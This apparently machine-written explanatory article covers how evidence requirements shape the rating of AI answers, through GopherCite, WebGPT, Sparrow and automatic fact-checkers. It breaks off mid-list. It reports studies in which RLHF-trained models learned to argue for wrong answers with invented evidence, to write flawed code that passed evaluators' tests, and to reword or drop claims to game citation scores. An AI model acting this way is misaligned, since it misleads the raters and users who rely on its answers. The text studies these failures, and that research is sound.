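# Claims that cannot be backed by quotations, links or tests

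## What an evidence requirement asks for and which claims fall outside it

An evidence requirement is a rule for rating an AI language model's answers, under which a claim earns credit only if a quotation, link or test backs it. People use the resulting scores to judge how far to trust the model, or to train it. Claims that earn no credit then tend to disappear from the answers or stay in them unchecked.

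### How ratings train a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and after that on people's ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a numerical score, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) outlines. The difference between two scores represents the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. In *WebGPT* (2021), a report on an early question-answering model that browsed the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues scaled the scores so that a one-point lead meant a 73% chance of being preferred (1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73). Once the reward model is trained, developers can use it in place of raters.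 They can sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Preference data typically record the question, the two answers and which answer won, but not the rater's reasons. Hou, Daumé and colleagues point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) that the raters themselves may not know why they chose as they did. If raters often choose for a bad reason, the reward model learns that reason along with the good ones.

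Confident prose is one such reason. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment with generated answers of varying assertiveness. Raters preferred the assertive ones, and the assertive tone also skewed which errors they marked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this problem as "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when a model trains against raters of this kind. Their model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training, their approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points with one reward model and 6.0 with another, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On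 questions the model got wrong both before and after training with the reward model built for this task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to argue consistently for false answers and to cherry-pick or invent evidence for them. The model was small, and three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, but raters usually work under time pressure, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being small.

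### From "is this true?" to "does this support it?"

A rater with a few minutes cannot research a technical question, so the obvious remedy is to require the model to supply evidence and give the rater an easier job. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge only whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, without requiring them to do their own research. The researchers argued that claims can be technical, subjective or vague, but that people can compare a claim with a source by a fairly clear procedure and agree more often when they do.

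Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, put the narrower question in a form that others have since adopted. A sentence *s* passes against a set of passages *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately left the truth of *s* to other methods. By 2025 the requirement could fit into one line of a model's instructions. The prompt in *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on an open model that searches the web and writes long reports, includes the line "Support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence."

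A claim is *supported* when the attached evidence is enough to establish it for the rater. A supported claim can still be false. *RARR* (2022), which presents a system that finds sources for text after a model has written it, acknowledges that even an encyclopedia contains errors. Its test also passes a claim if any source backs it, even if another source contradicts it. Requiring evidence leaves less room for persuasion, but a model can still persuade through its choice of sources. Nakano and colleagues noted that their procedure gives a model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, whether or not those references reflect the evidence fairly.

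The gain also depends on somebody reading the evidence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared answers by models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For roughly 800 conversations, the team also checked whether the cited pages backed the claims. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). Hou and colleagues found a different pattern in 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited papers. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 points when it led by one standard deviation in the number of citations, and rose by 1.8 points when it had a similar lead in the variety of sources. Both results are correlations, and the two groups judged different kinds of question,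 so the contrast only suggests that citations impress people who do not open them, while people who can judge a citation value it only if it is useful.

### Quotation, link and test

A verbatim quotation is the easiest backing to check, because a computer can confirm that the words appear in the source by matching text. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that was prevented from producing inexact quotations. The rater reads a few lines and decides whether they support the claim. But an exact quotation doesn't show what comes before and after it, whether the document is right, or whether many other documents disagree.

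A link by itself establishes less. It shows that a page exists and that a reader could go and look, but the passage that matters may be anywhere on the page. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 43% of them worked with citations to whole documents. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four AI search engines of the time and found that only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they stood beside, and only 51.5% of the sentences had full support. Those engines are long out of date, but a link is no harder to misplace now. One advantage of a link over a short quotation is that a whole document can support a claim that no single line of it contains.

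In a test, the rater or a program runs something and looks at the result. Usually it is computer code, which either returns the right output for a given input or does not. A test is the strongest of the three kinds of backing because it checks the thing itself rather than a description of it, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators judged programs and typically wrote two or three simple tests for each. To imitate this in training, the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, which averaged 34. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

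### Six kinds of claim with nothing to attach

A *checkable claim* is one that a rater or program can confirm or refute with a source or test. People ask models for much more than checkable claims. Only 19.3% of the prompts that Miroyan and colleagues gathered were simple factual lookups, even though every user knew the models could search the web. The rest called for responses such as analysis, recommendations and guidance.

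Suppose a woman is thinking of buying an old house. She gives a model the survey, energy bills, mortgage offer and some photographs, and asks for advice. A useful answer might contain all of the following.

- A new inference: "The damp in the back bedroom comes from the neighbor's gutter, because the stain grows only after rain from the west." Nobody has drawn this conclusion before, so there is no passage to quote.
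- A *synthesis claim*, which follows from several sources together and appears in none of them: "Living here will cost you more each month than your present rent." Each document holds one part of the sum, and none holds the total.
- A *claim of absence*: "Nobody has applied to build on the field behind the garden." The planning register has a line for every application and no line for the ones that people never made.
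- A forecast: "The new train station will open within five years." The event that would settle the matter has not happened yet.
- A value judgment: "The garden is worth the longer commute." Sources can give the size of the garden and the length of the commute, but no source can establish how much each should count.
- A *tacit judgment*, which people make reliably without being able to state its grounds in full: "Something is off about that roof." An experienced surveyor may be right about this nearly every time and still be unable to write down what gave it away.

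Some of these claims can have no evidence, while others have evidence that takes a lot of time or money to check. No quotation can settle a value judgment. Nothing can settle a forecast on the day the rater sees it, although documents may make it more or less likely. A tacit judgment has grounds, but the person making it cannot put them into words, and a track record is at best a substitute for them.

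Synthesis claims are often much easier to check. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three films that run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes. No single figure shows that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes, but anyone who knows that these films make up the trilogy can confirm it by adding. A claim that combines the results of two hundred medical trials is of the same kind, but checking it may take a specialist weeks. Claims of absence also vary in how hard they are to check. A rater can confirm that a rental contract has no clause about pets by reading it to the end, but nobody can read the whole internet to confirm that something is missing from it. A new inference may come with steps that a patient expert can follow, and in mathematics or programming a computer can sometimes check them.

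The distinction hardly matters to a rater with little time. The comparisons that Nakano and colleagues commissioned took about ten minutes each, so a rater could no more verify a claim that takes an afternoon to check than one that nobody could ever check. The distinction does matter to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because more time, better tools or a second model that assists the rater can make it feasible to check the first kind of claim, but not a claim such as that the garden is worth the commute.

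### Two ways to score what nobody can check

The designer of a rating scheme has to decide how to score these claims. Under a *count-as-failure rule*, a claim without evidence lowers the score just as a false claim would. Liu and colleagues followed this rule almost entirely, holding that every statement about the outside world needs a supporting citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Under a *leave-out rule*, the scorer removes claims that nobody can check and scores the rest. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) partly adopted this rule in *VERISCORE*, with a program that extracts claims from an answer and looks them up. The program skips opinions, advice and fiction because, they argue, counting them can penalize a model unfairly. Claims that pass this filter still count against the answer if the check is inconclusive, so the metric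 combines both rules.

The choice matters when measuring *factual precision*, the share of an answer's extracted claims that the evidence supports. For example, the woman with the house might receive two answers. Answer A makes ten supported claims, all facts from her documents. Answer B makes eight supported claims and adds the synthesis claim about her monthly costs and the forecast about the station.

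| | Count-as-failure rule | Leave-out rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Answer B | 8/10 = 80% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Answer B without the two claims | 8/8 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Answer B with the forecast reversed | 8/10 = 80% | 8/8 = 100% |

B is arguably the answer she needs. Suppose we train a model on this score, using a procedure that makes answers above the batch average more likely. If half the batch is like A and half like B, the average under the count-as-failure rule is 90%, so each round favors A over B, and the model learns to drop the two claims. It would learn this even if both claims were correct, because the score doesn't depend on whether they are.

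Under the leave-out rule, all the answers in the batch get the same score, so the score doesn't favor any of them. The model can forecast that the station will open in five years or that it will never open, and still score 100%. Training often draws on raters' general preferences too. When it does, those preferences are the only influence on the two claims, and confident prose returns where no evidence can correct it.

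A model may therefore replace its uncheckable claims with shallower ones that it can cite, or it may keep them and nobody checks them. The cases that follow test for both dangers.

The leave-out rule also doesn't always protect a claim from being dropped. Song and colleagues combine precision with coverage, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, up to a maximum of 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this score as its main metric. With *K* at 10, answer B has 100% precision and 80% coverage, so it scores 89%. If the model replaces its two uncheckable claims with two more facts from the energy bills, it scores 100%.

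One current training scheme combines the two treatments. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports, with a reward that includes a mark between 0 and 1 for each claim. When a sentence has no citation, a judge model decides whether it needs one. The sentence gets 0 if it does, and 1 if it is a transition, a summary or a step of reasoning. The claim about monthly costs could get either mark, since the judge's instructions list comparisons as needing a citation and summaries of already cited claims as not needing one. Exempt sentences also count toward the average instead of being left out, so a report with ten cited claims that average 0.8 can reach 0.9 by adding ten exempt sentences.

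These marks make up only 12% of the total reward, and Zhu and colleagues do reward conclusions elsewhere. Half of the total comes from a list of criteria for each question, and about 42% of those criteria concern reasoning, such as a comparison or a synthesis. The judge model receives supporting documents for the factual criteria but not for the reasoning criteria, so it has to grade the conclusion without a source to check it against.

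## GopherCite and WebGPT: answers that had to come with quotations

WebGPT, which OpenAI published in 2021, and GopherCite, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2022, were early attempts to require evidence for answers when training models on human ratings. Both systems, now obsolete, answered single questions and could not hold a conversation, and GopherCite could attach only one quotation to an answer. But their developers recorded exactly what raters had to do and where the method failed, and some of those failures still occur.

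### How GopherCite produced an answer

GopherCite was a fine-tuned version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It handled each question in five steps.

1. The system sent the question unchanged to Google Search and collected the top results.
2. The language model read one result at a time and wrote a candidate answer from it, going round the results until it had 16 or 64 candidates.
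3. Each candidate consisted of a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. While the model wrote the quotation, the software blocked any word that departed from the page.
4. A reward model scored the candidates, and the system picked the one with the highest score.
5. If even that score fell below a fixed threshold, the user got "I don't know" instead.

GopherCite wrote the claim first and the quotation second. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the model's actual reason for the claim. An exact quotation therefore showed that a page contained suitable words, but not how the model had arrived at its answer.

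### What the raters had to decide

Raters saw a question with two candidate answers and judged whether each was *plausible* and *supported*. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported only if the quotation covered the whole answer. Raters could not mark an answer as supported if they needed any further information or happened to know that it was false. They were not supposed to look anything up, and they did not see the page's address.

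Then they chose the better answer. If only one candidate had both marks, the instructions told them to prefer it. Otherwise they could go by helpfulness, fluency and how little they had to read. This comes close to counting a whole answer as a failure if its quotation doesn't fully support it. A deep, correct answer whose quotation left a gap lost to a shallow one that was fully supported, and the preference for less reading also favored shallow answers.

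Menick and colleagues recruited 113 raters whose judgments had matched the researchers' own at least 85% of the time in a trial. They first fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers with both marks. They then trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict both the preferred answer and the two marks. It received the question, the claim and the quotation but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same material as the raters.

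### Results on questions that already had a source

Raters marked 80% of the best version's answers as both plausible and supported on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with short factual answers. Reference answers by human annotators, each with a paragraph from Wikipedia, reached 83.5%. The best version scored 67% on 121 questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Much of this performance came from choosing among many candidate answers, as the same models' first attempts scored only 50% on Natural Questions and 46% on ELI5.

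These questions favored GopherCite, though. Menick and colleagues kept an ELI5 question only if its top-rated human answer contained a link. They did this to compare human answers fairly with GopherCite's, and they acknowledged that it made the questions easier to answer with support. From Natural Questions, they kept only questions for which annotators had found a short answer and a passage containing it. In both tests, then, someone had already found something to cite. The ELI5 filter excluded questions whose top-rated answer gave a person's own reasoning or experience without a link. The effect resembles a leave-out rule that removes whole questions instead of claims, and we can infer little from the 67% about how GopherCite would have done on the excluded questions.

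Even among the questions that remained, support for part of an answer could pass for support of the whole. One ELI5 question, from the researchers' random sample, was what makes Swiss watches so sought after. GopherCite answered that they cover the entire price range, from entry-level to luxury. The quotation supported this shallow claim about prices, but not the claim that people want the watches for that reason, which was what the questioner wanted to know. The raters gave the answer both marks, and the explanation went unchecked.

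Raters sometimes caught this when they marked plausibility. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. A handful of examples can show that a rater could check the quotation properly and still miss the gap, but not how often that happened.

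### When the true answer has nothing to quote

The researchers also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Raters who saw each claim with its quotation judged 59.3% of the answers to be supported and plausible. When raters saw the same claims without quotations, next to a list of trusted correct answers, they judged only 22.2% of the answers to be both truthful and informative. At least 37% of the answers were therefore rated supported and plausible but not both truthful and informative.

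Quoting also did not make the model more truthful. The original Gopher, which gave no quotations, answered truthfully 31.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for GopherCite. But Gopher also gave more uninformative answers, which are easy to keep truthful, and the two models scored about the same when truthfulness and informativeness were combined (21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite).

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page with the company's slogan. The raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though their comments suggest they knew it wasn't literally true. Their instructions didn't cover slogans, satire or fiction, so clearer instructions might have prevented some ratings like these.

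But Menick and colleagues saw a deeper problem. Red Bull doesn't make anyone grow wings, but if the search finds no page that says so, a system that must quote has nothing to support the true answer, while the false one has a quotation close enough for a rater to accept. When another of their questions asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", quoting an article against the myth that we use only ten percent. Both true answers are easy, but the one about the brain had a page to quote because enough people believe the myth for somebody to write against it.

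### The limits that the researchers listed

Other true claims have the same problem for different reasons. GopherCite could give only one quotation, but some claims need several, or an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. It could have quoted the house buyer's mortgage offer or energy bills, but neither alone would have supported the total monthly cost. Menick and colleagues also mention claims that can follow from a body of text without being stated anywhere in it. These include statistical claims, such as that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", and claims of absence, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher.

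Quotations can also make a claim look better supported than it is. A single study can convince a rater who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. On a contentious question, a quotation can present one side's view as settled, or a majority's opinion as fact. The researchers rejected a list of trusted websites as a solution to unreliable sources, partly because no list would cover every claim people care about. They hoped a second model arguing against the first could expose selective quotation, but doubted this would be enough for contentious claims.

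Allowing more quotations helps with the house buyer's costs, but it doesn't prevent selective quotation, because a model that gives ten quotations can choose all ten selectively.

### "I don't know" as an answer to missing evidence

A system that cannot find support can decline to answer. When Menick and colleagues set GopherCite to decline 30% of the questions, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5.

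The threshold withholds good answers as well as poor ones. Out of 100 Natural Questions, GopherCite would give about 80 good answers and 20 poor ones if it answered everything. With the threshold, it gives 70 answers, of which about 63 are good and 7 poor, so it withholds about 17 good answers and 13 poor ones. The ratio is better on ELI5, where it withholds about 11 good answers and 19 poor ones. Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a poor answer does.

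A "good" answer here still means one that is plausible and supported. The reward model was trained on the raters' marks, so it probably gave a low score to any answer without a fitting quotation, even a correct one. A user who reads "I don't know" cannot tell whether the search failed, the model had low confidence, or the answer was right but had no quotation to support it. The same threshold would probably let through an answer like "wings", which raters had marked as plausible and supported.

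GopherCite's model always produced an answer, and a threshold filtered the answers afterward. Later researchers rewarded models during training for declining to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the reward for "I don't know" controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

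Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculated when training favors answering over saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of *r*, the model answers correctly with probability *p*, and "I don't know" always earns *b*. Answering earns *pr* on average, so to a first approximation training favors answering if *pr* > *b* and "I don't know" if *b* > *pr*. They tested this with a small model that got 70% of a set of grade-school math problems right when it answered, so the two options earned the same on average at *b* = 0.7*r*. When *b* was sufficiently higher than that, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems. No run in which answering earned more on average ended that way.

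The model is rewarded for saying "I don't know", a claim it can't back with a quotation, without any check on whether it is true. A program can compare an answer to a math problem with the correct one, but it has no such reference for whether the model really didn't know.

The same comparison suggests why no reward for declining would have solved the Red Bull problem. Under an evidence requirement, *p* is the chance that a rater accepts the answer with its evidence. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, and raters accept "wings" with the slogan 60% of the time and a plain denial without a quotation 10% of the time. If *b*, the reward for "I don't know", is 0.5, the model does best to answer "wings". If *b* is 0.7, it does best to decline. No value of *b* makes the true answer the best choice, because the denial has a lower expected reward than "wings".

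*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) offered a partial remedy. It rewarded a model for declining unanswerable questions and for correctly naming the missing information, which gives the rater something to verify. The house buyer would also find it more helpful to read that nobody can trace the damp without inspecting the neighbor's gutter than to read "I don't know".

How often a model declines to answer also depends on more than the evidence, so it is a poor measure of how much evidence is missing. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested several models by giving them neutral evidence after different kinds of hint. Google's Gemma declined 31.9 percentage points less often when an earlier assistant message had confidently stated an answer than when it had no hint. OpenAI's gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often when a user insisted on a claim. That increase may partly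 reflect how responses were counted, because the insistent user asked for confirmation and saying the claim couldn't be confirmed counted as declining.

### WebGPT's case for references

WebGPT was slightly older than GopherCite but less restricted. It was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that worked in a text-only browser, where it could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and save passages. It had to save at least one passage before it could answer. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer from the question and the saved passages, and could draw on several of them. The model could also stop without answering and label the question as nonsense or controversial.

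Nakano and colleagues wanted references mainly because they make rating easier. If raters agree more often when they can compare claims with sources, their ratings are less noisy and researchers need fewer of them to train the reward model. Users also benefit because they can follow the sources themselves. The raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. There is no matching figure for rating without references, so the claim that references increase agreement is reasonable but unmeasured.

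Raters judged how trustworthy each source was, marked individual claims for support and relevance, and then chose the more useful of two answers. For that choice, the researchers suggested a rough order of priorities, starting with unsupported information, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question. Raters could use their own judgment, but one who followed the list would prefer a cautious answer that missed the point to a good answer with an unsupported step. Only the final choice was used in training. The reward model's training data therefore didn't show which claim had made an answer lose, and a model trained on its scores had no direct way to learn that one bad claim needed fixing and the rest of the answer was fine.

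Raters preferred the answers of WebGPT's best version to those of the people who had demonstrated the browser 56% of the time. With the references removed, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it replied that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. That is a true and sensible answer to a superstitious question, so a system that needs references can avoid answers like GopherCite's "wings". WebGPT's raters counted common knowledge as support and judged the reliability of sources, which may have helped, but the two teams' tests differ too much to tell. WebGPT still gave some false answers, such as telling a user that wishes can come true by the power of thought.

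### References that raters find convincing

Nakano and colleagues expected that more capable models and harder or more subjective questions would strengthen the incentive to cite whatever raters find convincing. They also worried that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than they were.

Their own evidence for the problem was weak. They asked about conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, wording the questions about each in skeptical, neutral and affirming ways. One affirming question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions got inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The wording had no clear effect on whether the answer rejected the false belief.

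A later study by Wen and colleagues provides stronger support. Their model learned to argue for wrong answers, and they compared the evidence it made up before and after training on ratings. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, evaluators found it more convincing, and in one case made-up statistics left the evaluators very confident in a wrong answer.

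Miroyan and colleagues found that public voters were somewhat more likely to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and somewhat less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. The voters may have had good reasons, since an encyclopedia article is often too broad for the question or too old for the news. But a model trained on these votes would learn to cite the sources voters like, which may not be the reliable ones.

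Better raters help. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, found that its users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Replacing the researchers with models may lose that advantage. Hou and colleagues gave four language models the same comparisons without access to the cited papers, so the models had little to judge by except how the citations looked. When an answer's sources were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, its chance of winning rose by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models as judges, compared with 1.8 points with human raters.

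### What later systems changed

DeepMind's next system, a dialogue agent called Sparrow, could reply with or without a quotation. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters four possible replies at each turn, two with a passage from the web and two without, and trained a reward model on their choices. Sparrow learned to show evidence for factual questions and to leave it out of small talk, and its decisions matched the raters' about 90% of the time. When it gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time.

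This removed the pressure to quote a slogan when no better page existed. But raters couldn't mark a reply without evidence as supported, only say whether it was plausible and whether facts from the internet could back it, so they judged such replies mainly on general appeal. To estimate how often Sparrow was right, Glaese and colleagues had to check the claims in 100 conversations themselves. They found that about 80% of the replies they could judge were true or mostly true.

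Raters were also unsure which claims need evidence. In 7% of cases, Sparrow cited nothing even though raters had said beforehand that it should. In about half of those cases, the raters decided after reading the reply that it didn't need a source. A reply that sounds complete can apparently persuade raters of this, which is a problem for any rule that lets them decide when evidence is needed.

The same team had GopherCite rated again on the same ELI5 questions, using the original procedure. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, compared with 67% the first time. The margins of error, about seven points either way, overlap, so the two results are compatible, but the original figure is best treated as approximate.

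Newer systems are no longer limited to one quotation. *DR Tulu* describes training a model directly on long reports with many sources, with graders whose criteria change as the model improves. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a judge model checks an agent's work against a list of criteria, including whether its pieces of evidence connect, and the reward is the share of criteria met. An answer about the house buyer's monthly costs could now cite a source for every figure in the sum.

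Exact quotation survives as a commercial feature. Anthropic splits a user's documents into sentences and lets its Claude models cite them for claims drawn from those documents. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, the software extracts the cited text itself, so a citation always points to a real passage. GopherCite offered the same guarantee in 2022, but it also had to attach a quotation to every answer. Anthropic's software doesn't guarantee that every fact has a citation, so the company advises developers to check for one when they use the feature to extract facts from documents.

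## Automatic fact-checkers and the sentences they skip

WebGPT's raters judged paragraph-length answers by hand. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so researchers have built programs to check them. These programs must first identify which parts of an answer are claims. They often discard advice, forecasts and conclusions at this step, before looking for evidence.

### How a program checks an answer

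The usual method is *extract-and-verify*. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, describe it in three steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. "She won it twice" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize twice."
2. The program looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed collection of documents or through a search engine.
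3. A language model reads the evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported.

The program then reports factual precision, the share of these claims that the evidence supports.

When a fact-checker has only two labels, supported and unsupported, it marks a claim as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or if the search finds nothing useful. A recommendation will therefore often get the same label as a wrong date. FActScore (2023), an early program that checks claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE (2024), which uses Google Search, check every claim in an answer. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, first removes claims it classifies as unverifiable. It keeps descriptions of a single event or state that a reliable source could confirm, and discards personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions.

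### Rules for leaving a sentence out

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives detailed rules for selecting sentences in Claimify, a program from Microsoft Research. A language model classifies each sentence by whether it contains anything verifiable, using the neighboring sentences as context. It does this three times, and Claimify keeps the sentence if at least two of the attempts label it verifiable. Claimify then drops any sentence that remains ambiguous in context and splits the rest into claims.

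Some exclusions are easy to accept. "Try to show appreciation to your friends" is advice, and "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" is too vague to look up. But others remove claims a reader may depend on. Under the guidelines for the study's human annotators, which closely match Claimify's own instructions, "The search results did not find any indication of X" contains no verifiable claim. The rule is meant for sentences about a model's inability to answer, but careful claims that something is absent often take the same form. If a model's answer to the house buyer included "The search results did not find any application to build on the field behind the garden", a checker following this rule would skip the sentence.

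Automatic fact-checkers usually skip concluding sentences too. Many of these only repeat what came before, so skipping them loses little. But a synthesis claim also tends to come last, after the facts it rests on, and a program can misclassify it as a summary.

Claimify can also cut a sentence down to its verifiable part. One example in the guidelines uses Jane's experience at a networking club as evidence that industry events can help new businesses get noticed. The annotators treat only the statement that Jane had an experience at the club as verifiable. A checker that does the same verifies that statement and discards the conclusion drawn from it, but the sentence still counts as containing a claim.

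An automatic fact-checker may keep a forecast if the writer attributes it to somebody. Claimify, for example, is instructed to keep a sentence saying that some economists expect a new regulation to double production costs immediately, while others predict a gradual increase. The program then only has to check whether economists make these predictions, not whether costs will double.

The criteria from FactBench, a collection of test questions taken from real conversations with language models, admit some forecasts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reproduces the criteria in full. A claim has to be specific, objective and about the past or present, but a claim about the future also passes if it states its own condition. For example, the claim that gold could get cheaper if people no longer wanted it for jewelry passes, while a bare hypothetical does not. The reasoning is that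 a stated condition lets a judge assess whether the claim is logical and plausible. That is a weaker standard than finding a source that confirms the claim, and the judge decides from the wording, not from evidence.

### One paragraph of advice under four sets of rules

Suppose the house buyer asks whether she should wait a year, and a model replies: "The council approved the new train station in March. Homes within a mile of a station on this line sell for 10% more than similar homes farther away. House prices in the village could rise by 10%. You should buy now." The reply consists of a fact, a comparison, a forecast and a recommendation. The table shows the results of applying the written rules by hand, assuming the programs have already filled in the names of the village and the railway line. The programs rely on language models, which might decide some cases differently.

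| Sentence | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify | FactBench criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: the council's approval | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Comparison: prices near stations | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Forecast: prices could rise | Checked | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
| Recommendation: buy now | Checked | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |

If the search supports the first two sentences and finds nothing for the others, factual precision is 50% when the program checks everything and 100% under the other three sets of rules. The 100% counts only the two sentences that the buyer could have looked up herself. She asked whether to wait, and under those three sets of rules the program skips the answer to that question.

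Small changes in wording would make the forecast eligible for checking again. "If the station opens, house prices in the village could rise by 10%" meets the FactBench criteria. "Local real estate agents expect prices to rise by 10%" would probably pass Claimify's rules, and a single quotation from an agent could support it. A model that must make citable claims could learn to write the second version, which gives the buyer the same impression but commits the model to much less.

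### How much the programs leave out

Metropolitansky and Larson ran several of these programs on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which contained 6,490 sentences. Every program used the same language model, so differences in their results come mainly from their instructions and design. Human annotators had marked 63% of the sentences used for the comparison as containing a factual claim.

| Program | Sentences left out | Factual sentences missed | Other sentences treated as factual |
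|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1.3% | 0.5% | 93.5% |
| Claimify | 41.7% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| VeriScore | 59.6% | 32.2% | 2.1% |

VeriScore left out about six sentences in ten. It almost never mistook an opinion for a fact, but it missed nearly a third of the sentences the annotators considered factual. Claimify's figures look best partly because the annotators worked from nearly the same rules as the program. One of the three annotators also co-wrote the study and settled most disagreements. A different definition of a factual claim would change all the figures in the last two columns.

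These figures measure how well the programs sort sentences. They give no error rate for the sentences left out, because the annotators were told not to consider whether a sentence was true. The annotators found a factual claim in about 36% of the sentences that VeriScore skipped, and a more thorough program could look those up. Measuring errors in the rest would take other methods. A forecast needs time to come true or fail, an inference needs an expert to review it, and a recommendation may have no agreed standard of error. Until somebody has done that work for a given set of answers, a factual precision of 90% from VeriScore describes the claims in roughly four sentences out of ten, and the other six could be better or much worse.

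### Claims that disappear without being skipped

SAFE extracts something from nearly every sentence, but it can still lose claims when it splits up an answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 questions. They judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete, and in about half of those SAFE had dropped a condition. One answer forecast what would happen to the price of gold if people stopped wanting it for jewelry. SAFE left out the condition and extracted the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more". The FactBench criteria require a forecast to state its condition, so the shortened version no longer meets them. How a program treats a forecast can therefore depend on how an earlier step cut the sentence.

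SAFE also lost links between claims. For each answer, it extracted an average of 24.5 claims and missed 1.24 statements that one thing caused or preceded another. An answer's whole argument can depend on a single "because," so even one missing link can matter. A program can confirm that the stain in the back bedroom grows after rain and that the neighbor has a gutter on that side without ever testing whether the gutter causes the stain.

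Liu and colleagues had people restore the missing context and then ran the verification step again. The label changed for 24.9% of the corrected claims. Far fewer claims were labeled supported and more were labeled contradicted, so the missing context had made the answers look better supported than they were. The researchers had deliberately picked answers with many incomplete claims, so the figure doesn't measure how often missing context changes labels in ordinary answers. Their own program, which uses three language models to find and repair incomplete claims, left 22.5% of the claims in these difficult answers incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE.

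### Tracing claims back to earlier citations

Long research reports pose another problem, because writers do not repeat a citation after every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 report-writing tasks and introduced a program that sorts the claims in each report into six types.

- A: The claim has its own citation.
- B: It relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section.
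- C: It relies on a citation in an earlier section.
- D: It recaps the report's own contents.
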